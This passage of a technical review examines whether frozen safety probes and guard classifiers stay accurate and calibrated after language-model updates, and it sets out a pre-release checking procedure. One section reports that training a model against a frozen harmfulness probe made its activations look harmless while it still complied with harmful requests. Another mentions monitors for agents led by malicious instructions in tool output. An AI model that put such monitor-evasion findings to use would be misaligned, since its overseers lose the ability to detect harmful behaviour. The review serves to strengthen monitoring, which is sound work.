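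| Change to the model | AUC of the frozen probe | AUC of a refitted probe |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.92 | 0.92 |
| 30° rotation that mixes coordinates 1 and 3 | 0.89 | 0.92 |
| 30° rotation that mixes coordinates 1 and 2 | 0.68 | 0.92 |
| Separate random shift for every prompt along coordinate 1, standard deviation 2 | 0.74 | 0.74 |

The safety direction turns by 30 degrees in both rotations. When the rotation involves coordinate 2, variation in topic enters the score and obscures the difference between the classes. The angle alone is therefore not enough to predict the damage, and Tsatsos found no clear relation between angle and change in AUC. Refitting the probe fully corrects for both rotations because they move every prompt by the same rule, but it doesn't help with the random shifts, which follow no rule that a new probe could learn.

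Real activations moved about as far as those in the simulation study. In a preliminary run, Tsatsos found average cosines of 0.79 to 0.96 between a prompt's activations in the base and distilled models, or angles of 16 to 38 degrees. Gaussian drift with σ = 0.02, the level at which Sahoo and colleagues report a collapse, rotates an embedding by about 31 degrees. The comparison is loose because the classifiers and texts differ, but it shows that the size of the movement does not by itself determine whether a probe fails.

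### What may reconcile the two studies

Much of the conflict between Tsatsos's and Duan's results disappears when we compare the same monitored property. Tsatsos trained only on XSTest. Duan's XSTest monitor, the refusal probe, was the most stable of the four, with a median AUC change of −0.005 and no operational failures. Tsatsos did not test privacy probes, which account for almost half of Duan's large drops.

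The choice of measure also exaggerates the contrast between the two studies. Tsatsos's transferred probes kept 88% to 99% of the separation that a probe trained on the successor achieved. Duan's harmfulness, high-stakes and refusal probes kept 88% to 92% of their original separation at the median. Duan's medians include the quantization cells, so the figures for fine-tuning alone would be lower, but the two studies' results still differ less than "almost no loss" and "43% big drops" suggest.

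However, the monitored property cannot explain everything. Bakker and Louizos (2026) repeated Duan's refusal test with XSTest, the same six layers and the same final token in *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models*. They describe their models, Qwen2.5-3B and Qwen2.5-7B, as the ones Duan used, but Duan's smaller model was Gemma, so only the 7B results allow a direct comparison. They fine-tuned both models on 256 or 512 examples from BeaverTails, a public safety dataset. Half the examples paired an unsafe request with a short stock refusal.

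Ordinary probes lost 4.8 to 8.1 points of AUC (on a 100-point scale) on the 7B model and 8.0 to 9.8 points on the 3B model. Quantization alone lowered AUC by less than half a point on the 7B model and by up to 3.6 points on the 3B model, most of it at a single layer. QLoRA was not consistently worse than LoRA when both used the same training data, which supports the suspicion that Duan's gap between the two is partly due to the choice of adapter.

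For the same property, prompts and 7B model, Duan found a stable probe, while Bakker and Louizos found one that deteriorated. Part of the difference may be statistical. Bakker and Louizos report averages over six layers, so a loss of 30 points at one layer would lower the average by 5. Duan reports medians and rates, which a single bad layer barely affects. The fine-tuning data also differed, and training on stock refusals may have shifted the activations in a way that was especially harmful to the probe.

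The amount of training in an update is a poor predictor of how much a frozen classifier will degrade. DeepSeek's distillation used 800,000 samples, and Tsatsos's probes still worked afterward, while training on a few hundred refusals caused noticeable degradation.

The position the probe reads from may matter more. The last token of a chat-formatted prompt comes just before the model's reply, and refusal tuning changes the first words of replies to unsafe requests. Tsatsos averaged the activations of the last eight tokens and used raw prompts without a chat template, which could have diluted any change at the final position. Without the template, Tsatsos's chat models also ran outside their normal format, so a probe on a deployed chat model could perform differently. Comparing both methods on the same fine-tuned model would be easy, but none of the three papers does this.

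The choice of layer looks less important. Tsatsos picked a well-performing layer for each probe, while Duan counted every layer in the grid. But Tsatsos also checked all layers with a simpler classifier that uses the safety direction, and the worst loss at any layer was 0.030. Trained probes might degrade more than this classifier because they also use finer patterns in the activations.

Finally, the test sets are small. Duan tests refusal probes on about 135 prompts, as do Bakker and Louizos. With 60 unsafe and 75 safe prompts, an AUC near 0.94 has a standard error of about 0.02, so differences of two or three points between studies could easily be due to chance. Tsatsos's intervals are also wide. For the distilled Qwen2.5-Math-7B, the interval reaches down to a loss of 0.045, slightly less than what Duan defines as a big drop, and Tsatsos warns that the true uncertainty is larger than the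 intervals show.

### Probes that combine several layers

Bakker and Louizos also tested a probe design that lost less performance after fine-tuning. Instead of raw activations, the probe's input is a list of each prompt's angles to 315 fixed anchor prompts. The "global" version joins the activations of all six layers into one vector before computing the angles. After fine-tuning, these probes lost 0.1 to 1.2 points on the 7B model and 3.3 to 4.2 on the 3B model, less than half the loss of ordinary probes in every setting.

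The anchors alone do not seem to be the reason. When Bakker and Louizos computed the angles separately at each layer, the probes on the 7B model lost 6.5 to 13.0 points, more than the ordinary probes lost. Joining the layers probably explains much of the benefit, since a disturbance at one layer then has less influence. The comparison does not include an ordinary probe trained on all six layers together, which would show how much the anchors contribute. Recomputing the anchors with the updated model did not consistently help.

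### Training against the probe

In the studies so far, the fine-tuning had no connection to the probe. A developer can also use a probe's score as a training signal, which pushes activations directly along w. *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026) fine-tuned models to produce activations that a harmfulness probe scores as harmless. When the probe stayed frozen, the activations crossed to the harmless side of its boundary, but the models still complied with harmful requests. Newly fitted probes could still detect the harmfulness. Harmful behaviour fell substantially only when the researchers kept updating the probe during training.

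Once a developer has trained a model against a frozen probe, that probe is useless as a monitor, however small the overall change to the model. To check the result, the developer needs a different probe, fitted after the training.

### Version changes of frontier models

None of these papers tests a frozen probe on successive versions of a frontier model. The largest model they test across an update has 32 billion parameters, and the updates are quantization, small adapters and the step from a base model to its immediate successors.

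How far the results carry over depends on how the developer made the new version. If training continued from the old weights, Duan's and Tsatsos's results are a reasonable starting point. If the developer pretrained a new model, a frozen probe is likely to be useless even if it runs. When Bakker and Louizos moved ordinary probes between Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, the probes performed at chance on the study's main trivia and safety tasks.

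Reinforcement learning is another gap in the evidence. Tsatsos examined a few open models trained from their bases by reinforcement learning alone, and their activations had hardly changed. The average cosine with the base model was at least 0.9998, and the AUC changed by at most 0.002. Tsatsos therefore draws no conclusion about reinforcement learning in general, and a frontier developer may train for much longer. Outside researchers cannot test this through an API that returns no activations, so the developer would have to run stored, labelled prompts through both versions of the model and publish the AUCs of the frozen probe and a refitted one.

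## Why confidence scores do not show that a classifier has failed

A high mean confidence does not show that a classifier still works after an update, because the confidence and the prediction come from the same score, and an update that corrupts one corrupts the other. An operator might still rely on mean confidence because the classifier produces a confidence with every prediction at no extra cost, while labelled prompts take time and money.

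### A score pushed across the boundary

With a threshold of 0.5, a linear classifier predicts "harmful" when its raw score s is above zero. The points where s is exactly zero form the decision boundary, and an activation lies at a distance of |s|/‖w‖ from it. The confidence is

confidence = 1/(1 + e^(−|s|)),

so for a given classifier it depends only on that distance. It is 0.5 on the boundary and approaches 1 far away from it, on either side.

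Suppose a harmful prompt has a raw score of 2, and an update to the host model shifts the score downward.

| Shift | New score s | Probability of harm | Prediction | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2 | 0.88 | Harmful (right) | 0.88 |
| −1 | 1 | 0.73 | Harmful (right) | 0.73 |
| −3 | −1 | 0.27 | Harmless (wrong) | 0.73 |
| −4 | −2 | 0.12 | Harmless (wrong) | 0.88 |
| −5 | −3 | 0.05 | Harmless (wrong) | 0.95 |

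Shifts of −1 and −3 give the same confidence, although the prediction is right after the first and wrong after the second. After a shift of −5, the prediction is wrong, and its confidence is higher than when it was right.

If an update reversed the sign of every score, every decision would flip but each confidence would stay the same. In the earlier example with fifteen prompts, accuracy would fall from 87% to 13% while mean confidence stayed at 82%. Conversely, an update that halved every score would lower the confidence of the prompt in the table from 0.88 to 0.73 without changing any decision.

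### The figures from the simulation study

Sahoo and colleagues explain their results the same way. They argue that random noise in the embedding can flip the sign of a score but doesn't systematically reduce its magnitude, so the wrong predictions remain confident. In their simulation, accuracy fell to 51.7% while mean confidence fell from 0.85 to 0.73, a drop of 12 percentage points (the 14% in their abstract is the relative drop). They report that 72% of the errors had a confidence above 0.8.

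They also measured the expected calibration error (ECE), which sorts predictions into bins by confidence, takes the gap between mean confidence and accuracy in each bin, and averages the gaps, with larger bins counting for more. In symbols,

ECE = Σ (n_b/N) · |accuracy_b − confidence_b|,

where n_b is the number of predictions in bin b and N is the total. With five bins between 0.5 and 1, the ECE rose from 1.2% before drift to 22.6% at maximum drift.

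Several of these numbers conflict with others in the same paper.

| Quantity | Main text | Conflicting figure |
|---|---|---|
| Errors with confidence above 0.8 | 72% of errors | 38.4% of all test comments, which is 79.5% of errors |
| ECE before drift | 1.2% | 6.1%, in a figure caption |
| ECE at maximum drift | 22.6% | 26.9%, in the same caption |
| Accuracy of very confident predictions | 56% | 36%, in the same caption |

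The 79.5% comes from dividing 38.4% by the error rate of 48.3%. The paper also gives silent-failure rates of 35.2% for the base model and 42.1% for the instruction-tuned one. Its appendix defines the rate as a share of errors, which contradicts the 72%. But as a share of all comments, 35.2% would be close to the 34.8% that the 72% implies, so the authors may have mixed up the two denominators.

Of the two baselines for the ECE, the caption's 6.1% is more believable than 1.2%. With a mean confidence of 0.85, an ECE of 1.2% requires an accuracy of about 84% to 86%. But in the bell-curve model used earlier, an AUC of 0.85 to 0.90 corresponds to an accuracy of only 77% to 82% on balanced data, which would put the ECE at 3% or more. The classifier was therefore probably somewhat overconfident before any drift.

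The share of confident errors is also hard to reconcile with the mean confidence. If noise leaves a classifier at chance, toxic and harmless comments have the same distribution of scores, so right and wrong predictions are equally confident. About 72% of all predictions would then be above 0.8. The mean would be at least 0.716, and it would be that low only if all of those predictions were at 0.8 and the rest at 0.5, which is unlikely. If the share is 79.5%, the minimum is 0.739, which is above the reported mean of 0.73. The figures probably come from different runs or levels of drift. Both are consistent with many errors being confident, but the exact percentage is unreliable.

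### A fall of 0.12 is easy to detect

Sahoo and colleagues conclude that standard monitoring misses these failures because a mean confidence of 70% to 75% can look acceptable. This is true of an alarm with a fixed threshold. An alarm set to go off below 0.70 would not have gone off at 0.73. They also describe a balanced accuracy of 50% to 55% as superficially acceptable, which is odd because that is close to chance and computing it requires labels.

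An alarm that detects changes in mean confidence would have gone off at once. The paper does not report the spread of the confidences, but a standard deviation of 0.15 is a reasonable assumption for numbers between 0.5 and 1. The mean of 2,000 confidences then has a standard error of 0.15/√2000, or 0.0034, so a fall of 0.12 is about 36 standard errors. If the operator compares two separate samples of 2,000, the fall is still 25 standard errors, and it is more than 15 even with the widest spread these means allow. With only 50 prompts before the update and 50 after it, the difference would be four standard errors.

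These calculations cover only sampling error. Live traffic also varies from day to day, so an alarm on it needs a wider margin. Scoring the same stored prompts before and after an update avoids this variation.

An operator can't tell from the alarm whether accuracy has fallen, because a harmless update could lower confidence as much as the simulated failure did. For example, if every prediction had a confidence of 0.85, an update that multiplied all logits by 0.57 would lower mean confidence to 0.73, the same fall as in the simulation, without changing any decision.

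False alarms of this kind are common with real updates. Shire and Kim tried a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which responds to any difference between two sets of scores, on stored harmless prompts. The test caught most of the cases in which the frozen threshold had failed open or closed, but it also raised an alarm in 46% of the cases in which the threshold had not failed. A check that directly estimated the false-positive rate raised an alarm in only 10% of those cases.

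### Estimating accuracy without labels

Some methods try to estimate accuracy from a classifier's confidence scores on unlabelled data. The simplest uses the mean confidence as the estimate, which is correct if the classifier is well calibrated on the new data. In the simulation study, this estimate would have been 73% when the true accuracy was 51.7%.

*Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance* (Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues, 2022) proposed a better method, average thresholded confidence (ATC). The operator chooses a confidence cutoff so that the number of labelled examples below it equals the number the classifier gets wrong. The estimated error rate on new, unlabelled data is the share of examples below the same cutoff.

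Before the update, the classifier makes two errors on the fifteen prompts, so ATC uses a cutoff of 0.65, which leaves two confidences below it (0.55 and 0.60). After the upward shift, three confidences are below 0.65, which gives an estimated accuracy of 12/15, or 80%. This estimate is correct, even though only one of those three predictions is an error, because ATC estimates the number of errors without identifying them. It also doesn't distinguish false alarms from missed harm, so it doesn't show that false alarms have risen from one to three.

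Had the update reversed every score instead, ATC would still have estimated 87%, and the true accuracy would have been 13%.

Garg and colleagues kept each classifier fixed and changed the data. On Civil Comments, which Sahoo and colleagues also used, ATC's estimates were off by 7.1 percentage points on average, compared with 11.0 for mean confidence after recalibration. On Amazon reviews, ATC's error was only 1.6 points, but on image collections with kinds of objects absent from the training data, the better version of ATC was off by 7 to 18 points. New types of jailbreak could pose a similar difficulty for a safety classifier. With an error of 7 points, ATC could still detect a collapse from 85% to 50%, but it could not confirm or rule out a loss of 5 points.

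Garg and colleagues also proved that no method of this kind can work for every shift. Suppose a classifier flags 200 of every 1,000 prompts, and 150 of the flagged prompts are harmful. A month later it flags 400 of every 1,000, with the same mix of confidences. If the extra 200 come from a wave of attacks, 350 of the 400 flagged prompts are harmful. If they are harmless questions about a new horror film, only 150 are. The unlabelled scores can be identical in both cases, so an estimate based on them would be wrong in at least one.

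Every such method therefore needs an assumption about what has changed and what hasn't. *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (2026) describes the usual one, that inputs become more or less common but the probability of each label given the input stays the same. Traffic drift can satisfy this assumption, for example when users start asking more questions of a familiar kind.

A host update is different because an activation vector that used to come from a harmless recipe may afterwards come from a request for poison. This changes the probability of harm given the vector, which the method assumes stays fixed. Shire and Kim cite a concurrent paper on probes that predict the errors of vision-language models. It gives a similar proof that no correction computed only from unlabelled scores can be calibrated for every update.

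ATC would probably have missed the simulated collapse too. If 72% of predictions had a confidence above 0.8, as the reported figures suggest, any cutoff below 0.8 would have produced an accuracy estimate of at least 72%. Garg and colleagues describe a milder failure in a small theoretical model with one feature that reliably predicts the label and another that only correlates with it. If the reliable feature takes a narrower range of values in the new data, ATC overestimates accuracy.

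Harmful requests are usually rare, which can also make a safety classifier's accuracy and confidence scores misleading. If 1% of requests are harmful, a classifier that flags nothing is 99% accurate. On a test set where half the prompts are harmful, a well-calibrated score of 0.90 means a 90% probability that the prompt is harmful. If only 1% of live requests are harmful and nothing else differs, the same score means a probability of about 8%.

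Li, Kamnitsas and colleagues (2026) address the imbalance in *Estimating Performance for Safe Deployment of Machine Learning Models* by calibrating confidence separately for each class. This lets them estimate F1 (a combination of precision and recall) and AUC as well as accuracy, which should help an operator who cares more about missed harm than overall accuracy. But the estimates still come from the model's own confidence, so they would be wrong if an update reversed the scores.

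### Calibration of guard models

A text-level guard is not affected by shifting activations, but its confidence is often unreliable even without an update. These guards typically answer with a word such as "safe" or "unsafe". Their confidence is the probability they assign to that word, after the probabilities of the two words are rescaled to add up to 1.

Liu, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *On Calibration of LLM-based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation*, tested nine guards on twelve public benchmarks. The lowest average expected calibration error (ECE) was 14.4% for prompts (WildGuard) and 11.4% for replies (MD-Judge). In the plotted confidence distributions for Llama Guard, Llama Guard 3 and WildGuard, most predictions had a confidence above 90%. High accuracy did not guarantee good calibration. On a set of jailbreak prompts, WildGuard had an F1 of 92.8% but an ECE of 34.9%.

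In the same study, a guard's calibration depended on which model wrote the replies. The original Llama Guard's expected calibration error (ECE) ranged from 10.5% on replies from Llama 2 to 49.4% on replies from Solar. After an operator replaces the host model, a confidence of 95% may therefore correspond to a different accuracy, even though the guard is unchanged. A low ECE also doesn't show that a guard detects harm well. Llama Guard had its lowest F1, 44.4%, on the Llama 2 replies, where its calibration was best. A classifier that reported 50% for every prompt in a balanced test set would have an ECE of zero but couldn't distinguish harmful prompts from safe ones.

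Recalibration helped only a little. Temperature scaling divides the raw scores by a constant, which makes the confidences less extreme without changing any decision. Liu and colleagues chose the constant on XSTest and applied it to the other benchmarks. This lowered Llama Guard's average ECE on prompts from 28.5% to 26.3% and WildGuard's from 14.4% to 14.0%. Contextual calibration measures a guard's bias by giving it a blank input. It helped most guards slightly on prompts but raised WildGuard's ECE to 24.1%. On replies, it raised MD-Judge's ECE from 11.4% to 33.3%.

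Newer guards do somewhat better. *Safety Reconstructed* (Lek, Mălan and colleagues, 2026) compared thirteen guards on seven datasets. Average ECEs ranged from 8.8%, for the team's own LLaDA-Guard, to 25.8%, for a small Granite Guardian model. The largest Qwen3Guard was the best at ranking unsafe text above safe text, but its ECE was 13.8%, and 23.5% on harmless prompts that look unsafe, such as a question about killing a mosquito.

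The two studies disagree about the same guards on benchmarks with the same names.

| Guard | Benchmark | ECE, Liu and colleagues | ECE, Lek and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| WildGuard | ToxicChat | 19.8% | 8.0% |
| WildGuard | OpenAI Moderation | 33.8% | 20.6% |
| Llama Guard 3 | ToxicChat | 14.5% | 7.7% |
| Llama Guard 3 | BeaverTails | 32.3% | 26.6% |

Differences in prompt templates, data preparation or binning could explain the gap. Whatever the cause, an operator can't assume that a guard's published ECE holds for another deployment.

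A classifier can be well calibrated on a given test set. *When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?* (2026) reports an expected calibration error of 4.3% for a guard that outputs only a label, and 1.5% after temperature scaling. *UniGuard* (2026) trains for calibration by presenting the same case in several formats and penalizing overconfidence more than underconfidence, because a person can review an uncertain case but a confident error goes through without review. Better calibration makes confidence more useful for deciding which requests to send to a reviewer.

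Confidence scores can be much less informative when a guard writes out its reasoning before the verdict. In *When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?*, 99.8% of the scores from such a guard were at zero or one, and the guard kept only about a tenth of its recall when the false-positive rate was limited to 1%. The written reasoning has usually settled the answer before the guard gives its verdict, so the guard's mean confidence would stay close to 1 whether the reasoning was right or wrong.

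## Checking a classifier before an updated model is released

An operator planning an update has both versions of the host model and can run the same labelled examples through each to compare the classifier's decisions. Because the operator knows when the change will happen, a planned update does not need a streaming detector, which watches incoming data for a change at an unknown time.

The check has five steps:

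1. List every classifier that reads the updated model's activations or replies.
2. Run the same stored, labelled prompts through the old and the new model.
3. Compare AUC, recall and the false-positive rate at the threshold in use, overall and for each category of harm.
4. Reset the threshold on harmless prompts and measure again.
5. Release the model or hold it back, according to limits fixed before anyone saw the results.

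### The list and the stored prompts

The list of classifiers to check includes activation probes on the host model and text-level guards that screen its replies. If the update replaces an embedding model, the list also includes the classifiers that use its embeddings. For each probe, the operator records the layer, the token positions, the rescaling statistics, the threshold and the intended false-positive rate.

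Each model should receive the stored prompts in its production format, and the probe should read the same positions as in production. Shire and Kim tested a frozen probe on the update from the Llama 3 chat model to Llama 3.1. When the probe averaged activations over the user's message, its false-positive rate more than doubled. When it read only the last position of the chat template, the rate fell by at least half. They also chose the layer again for the second test, so the position may not be the only cause. Still, an operator who tests one configuration and deploys another could prepare for the wrong kind of failure.

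Running the old model again is safer than relying on its figures from the last release, because the classifier's threshold may already be off. In *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies*, Gao (2026) tested monitors that predict whether an AI agent will follow malicious instructions hidden in a tool's output. Thresholds meant to give a 10% false alarm rate gave 18.7% to 20.0% on new tasks, even though the agent's model had not changed. An operator who compared an updated model's 20% with the 10% on file would have blamed the update for the increase.

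The comparison should use the classifier's decisions rather than raw activation vectors. Shire and Kim ran the same model weights on two types of graphics processor. The activations matched exactly at only 1 of 17 layers, but the false-positive rate changed by less than 0.3% of its value at every layer.

### Which classifiers to check first

An operator with dozens of probes may not have time to check them all. Duan trained predictors that estimate, before anyone tests the updated model, how much AUC each probe will lose. The predictors' inputs include the type of update, the monitored property, the layer, the probe's accuracy on the old model and the distance between the two class averages. Duan compared them with eight lookup tables. Each table predicts that a probe will lose the average amount lost in similar past cases, such as those with the same update and layer.

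Duan scored the predictions by Spearman correlation, which is 1 if the predicted order of the losses matches the real order and about 0 if the two are unrelated. Each test withheld one group of cases from training. Duan decided beforehand to count the predictors as successful if the best one beat the best table by at least 0.05 in two of the four tests.

| Withheld from training | Best lookup table | Best predictor | Margin |
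|---|---|---|---|
| One update | 0.632 | 0.724 | +0.092 |
| One monitored property | 0.617 | 0.669 | +0.053 |
| One family of updates | 0.581 | 0.717 | +0.136 |
| One model | 0.643 | 0.669 | +0.026 |

The predictors met the criterion, but not on an unseen model, the case that matters to almost every operator outside the study. Duan notes that with only two models, the predictors had little chance to learn what carries over from one to another. The margin for an unseen property is also thin, and the comparison slightly favours the predictors because Duan took the best of four kinds of predictor, each with up to four sets of inputs, but the best of only eight tables.

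When Duan ranked the cases by predicted risk and checked only the top 30%, the predictor found up to 38 percentage points more of the big drops than the alternatives. On a new model, a simple table that puts fine-tuning ahead of quantization and privacy probes ahead of refusal probes would probably do nearly as well. Either ranking only sets the order of the checks, and Duan warns that it must not replace measurement.

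### Steady AUC, changed decisions

Three of the updates that Shire and Kim tested show how far a classifier's decisions can change while its AUC stays steady. They set each threshold so that the classifier flagged 1% of harmless prompts before the update.

| Update | AUC | False-positive rate | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B, base to chat | 0.917 → 0.911 | 1.01% → 15.12% | 40% → 79% |
| Mistral-7B chat, v0.1 to v0.2 | 0.978 → 0.973 | down by about 95% | 74% → 37% |
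| OLMo-2-7B, one later training step | 0.986 → 0.986 | up by about 5% | 83% → 84% |

Someone who looked only at the AUC column would release all three updates, including the first, which would give reviewers too many false alarms, and the second, which would miss half of the harmful prompts previously detected.

Shire and Kim also tried an alarm based on Duan's criteria, which is triggered by a large drop in AUC or an operational failure. Across 156 combinations of update and layer, it flagged only 1.9% of the cases in which the false-positive rate had at least doubled or halved. An alarm that compared how many stored harmless prompts reached the threshold before and after the update flagged 93.6% of those cases and gave a false alarm in 11.4% of the others.

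When the target rate is low, few stored prompts reach the threshold and the count is noisy. Shire and Kim's alternative uses the mean μ and standard deviation σ of all the harmless scores. If T is the threshold, the estimated change in the false-positive rate is

G = [1 − Φ((T − μ_new)/σ_new)] / [1 − Φ((T − μ_old)/σ_old)].

Suppose the threshold T is 2.33 standard deviations above the old mean, which flags 1% of scores if they follow a bell curve. An update then raises the mean by half a standard deviation and widens the spread by 10%. T is now (2.33 − 0.5)/1.1 = 1.66 new standard deviations above the new mean and flags 4.8% of scores, so the ratio G is nearly 5. Real scores often include more extreme values than a bell curve predicts, so G is more useful for detecting a shift than for measuring its size.

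Comparing the models' activations is not a reliable substitute for testing the classifier. Between the Llama 3 base model and Llama 3.1, linear CKA, a common similarity measure with a maximum of 1, was at least 0.993 at every layer, but the frozen probe's false-positive rate still more than tripled.

Operators should also compare recall at the false-positive rate they use. In Duan's data, the high-stakes monitor had the largest median loss of recall at a 1% false-positive rate, but at a 5% rate the privacy monitor lost twice as much, 14 points.

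### How many examples the check needs

The following calculations use standard formulas. Suppose an update lowers recall from p₁ = 0.90 to p₂ = 0.85. The operator accepts a 5% risk of a false alarm when recall has not fallen, and wants an 80% chance of detecting this loss. If the two versions run on different sets of harmful examples, each set needs

n = (1.645 + 0.842)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)² = 6.18 × 0.2175 / 0.0025 ≈ 540.

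Using the same examples for both versions takes far fewer, because only the examples whose outcome changes carry information about the difference. Suppose the classifier catches 7% of them only with the old model and 2% only with the new one. Then 9% change outcome, recall falls by 5 points, and the requirement is

n = [1.645 × √0.09 + 0.842 × √(0.09 − 0.05²)]² / 0.05² ≈ 220.

The reduction in examples depends on how many outcomes change. To detect the same 5-point loss, the operator needs about 120 examples if 5% of outcomes change and 370 if 15% change. If the outcomes under the two models were unrelated, 22% would change and the operator would again need about 540.

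A classifier might catch 198 of 220 harmful prompts with the old model and 187 with the new one, missing 15 that it used to catch and catching 4 that it used to miss. If losses and gains were equally likely, 15 or more of the 19 changes would be losses about 1% of the time. An operator who had kept only the totals would have to treat them as separate samples. A drop at least that large would then occur by chance about 6% of the time, which is too often to justify an alarm.

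Low false-positive rates take many more examples. To measure a rate of 0.1% to within 0.05 percentage points, with 95% confidence, the operator needs

n = 1.96² × 0.001 × 0.999 / 0.0005² ≈ 15,000

harmless prompts, of which only about 15 would be flagged. A set of 1,000 is enough to notice a rise from 1% to 15%, but says little about a target of 0.1%. If the true rate were 0.1%, the operator would see no false alarms 37% of the time, and even if it doubled, 14% of the time.

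These numbers assume independent examples, but messages from the same conversation are not independent, and their false alarms accumulate. Gao calculates that a classifier with a 5% false-positive rate per check will flag 40% of harmless tasks if each task involves ten independent checks. An operator whose reviewers handle whole conversations should therefore count false alarms per conversation.

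### Resetting the threshold

To reset the threshold, the operator scores the stored harmless prompts with the updated model and chooses the lowest threshold that flags no more than the target share of them. With 1,000 prompts and a 1% target, that is about the tenth-highest score. The probe stays the same and the prompts need no new labels. In nine tests of frozen probes, Shire and Kim found that resetting the threshold this way brought the average false-positive rate back to between 0.98 and 1.02 times its target.

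Resetting the threshold does not always restore recall to its old level. After the base-to-chat update of Mistral-7B, recall at the reset threshold was 35% on one dataset, down from 40% before the update, and 63% on another, down from 71%. In the other seven tests, it stayed close to the old figure or rose. The operator therefore has to measure recall again after the reset.

The false-positive rate also needs to be measured again on harmless prompts that weren't used to set the threshold, because the threshold was chosen to meet the target rate on the prompts that were. Even if the threshold is correctly reset to the tenth-highest of 1,000 scores, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 0.5% to 1.7%.

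An operator who needs more certainty has to set the threshold higher. Suppose it is the highest of m harmless scores, and the classifier flags only what scores above it. The chance that the true false-positive rate still exceeds a limit α is at most (1 − α)^m. To keep that chance below 5%, Gao requires

m ≥ ln 0.05 / ln(1 − α),

which is 59 harmless examples for a limit of 5%. The same formula gives 299 for 1% and 2,995 for 0.1%. These are bare minimums, and such a high threshold may catch little harm. With 1,000 examples and a 1% limit, Gao's method would flag only four of them instead of ten.

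One of Gao's tests had only 23 independent harmless examples, too few to certify a threshold for either a 5% or a 10% limit. The procedure set no threshold, so the monitor raised no alarms, which a careless reader could have mistaken for a false-positive rate of zero.

The reference prompts must also be harmless. Shire and Kim deliberately put ten high-scoring harmful prompts into a reference set of 1,000, and the classifier caught less than 2% of harmful prompts at the reset threshold. Ten labelling errors among the highest scores would have much the same effect. Unreviewed live traffic is therefore a poor reference, and the operator should restrict who can edit the stored set.

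Finally, the stored prompts have to resemble the traffic. Tsatsos set thresholds that caught 90% of the unsafe prompts in XSTest and applied them to toxic prompts from OR-Bench.

| Base model | Unsafe XSTest prompts caught | Toxic OR-Bench prompts caught |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 90% | 19% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 90% | 22% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 90% | 22% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 90% | 34% |

The probes gave the OR-Bench prompts lower scores even though the model had not been updated. An operator could compare two model versions on XSTest, find no difference, and still release a classifier that misses most of the harmful requests its users send.

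### Averages that hide one category

Suppose a test set has ten equally large categories of harm, and recall falls from 90% to 50% in one of them but stays at 90% in the rest. Overall recall falls only to 86%, so the classifier would pass a check that allows a drop of up to 5 points.

Shire and Kim deliberately produced such cases by training updates that affected one category of harm. In three of the five updates aimed at a single category, recall in that category fell by at least 10 points, but neither overall AUC nor the estimated false-positive rate triggered an alarm. A separate check using 47 to 99 labelled harmful prompts per category flagged all three. They designed this check after seeing the results, so it still needs to be tested on new cases.

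Small test sets can detect only large losses. If recall in a category falls from 90% to 75%, and 19% of the examples change outcome, about 50 examples give an 80% chance of detecting the fall. Detecting a 5-point loss takes about 220 examples per category. Testing ten categories at the 5% level gives a 40% chance of at least one false alarm if the tests are independent. Using a 0.5% level for each test reduces that chance to about 5%, but detecting a 5-point loss then takes about 420 examples per category.

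Harmless prompts need categories too, especially one for requests that only sound dangerous. After the update from Phi-3-mini to Phi-3.5-mini, the overall false-positive rate in Shire and Kim's test rose by 17%, but the probe flagged the safe prompts in XSTest more than twice as often as before. Tsatsos also found that probes at their default threshold of 0.5 flagged more of the alarming but harmless prompts in OR-Bench after an update, with rates of 29% to 42% on the base models and 38% to 68% on their distilled successors.

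The mix of harmless prompts also affects AUC. When Tsatsos tested the probes on toxic prompts and ordinary instructions, such as a request for health tips, every probe had an AUC of at least 0.94. The base probes scored far lower when the harmless prompts were alarming. An operator whose harmless test prompts are all ordinary instructions will overestimate how well the classifier handles difficult cases.

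### Classifiers that read replies

Stored examples are not enough to check a classifier that reads replies, because the updated model may reply differently to the same prompts. For example, the old model may have answered a request for a poison recipe that the new model refuses, so the label "harmful" would be wrong for the new reply. The operator has to generate new replies with the updated model and have people label them, or use a labelling method that people have checked.

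If the classifier is an activation probe, the operator can still use the old replies. Feeding them to the new model as fixed text shows how much the activations have changed, while the new replies show how the classifier handles the text it will receive after release. A text-level guard gives an old reply the same score as before, so only the new replies are useful for checking it.

There is little direct evidence on classifiers that read replies. In Duan's small check, probes on replies lost more AUC than probes on prompts, so results for prompts may not carry over to replies.

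The new replies also weaken the paired comparison. Both models receive the same prompts, but one may give a harmful reply where the other does not, so the number of harmful replies needed from each version rises towards 540. If the new model complies with only 2% of harmful requests, collecting 540 takes about 27,000 requests. Sampling several replies to each request helps, but these replies tend to be similar, so each adds less information than an independent example.

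### Old and leaked test prompts

A test set can lose its value if the model has trained on it. Shire and Kim tried to prevent this by removing 7,598 training examples whose prompts appeared in their test data. But they searched only the prompt field, and 763 test items remained elsewhere in the conversations, including 7.9% of one dataset's harmless prompts. After they excluded the exposed items, the damage to the frozen probe was still evident, but the share of undamaged cases that their check correctly cleared fell from 98.7% to 78.4%, a drop they could not explain.

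Test requests can also leak into the classifier's own training data. Gao found that 207 of the 969 test requests in a published dataset also appeared in its training set. The overlap made little difference to recall, which at the 5% threshold was 71.9% on all test requests and 70.7% on the unseen ones. An operator can't know whether overlap matters without running this comparison, and a search for identical texts will not find paraphrases.

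A test set becomes outdated as users find new ways to phrase harmful requests. The operator can keep a fixed core of prompts, so results remain comparable between releases, and add recently reviewed traffic each time. Both the current and updated models have to run on the added prompts. Otherwise, a fall in the classifier's recall might only be due to the new prompts being harder.

### Setting the limits

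An operator who chooses the limits after seeing the results can easily settle on ones that the update happens to pass. Gao, like Duan, set a limit in advance, requiring a recall of at least 80%. Shire and Kim disclose that they chose their cutoffs for failing open and failing closed after they had the first scores.

For a probe with a target false-positive rate of 1%, an operator might require that the rate on ordinary prompts stay between 0.5% and 2%, that overall recall fall by less than 5 percentage points, and that recall in any one category fall by no more than 15. The right limits depend on how much review the operator can do and how serious a missed request would be. If there are too few examples to tell whether the probe meets a limit, it should fail the check.

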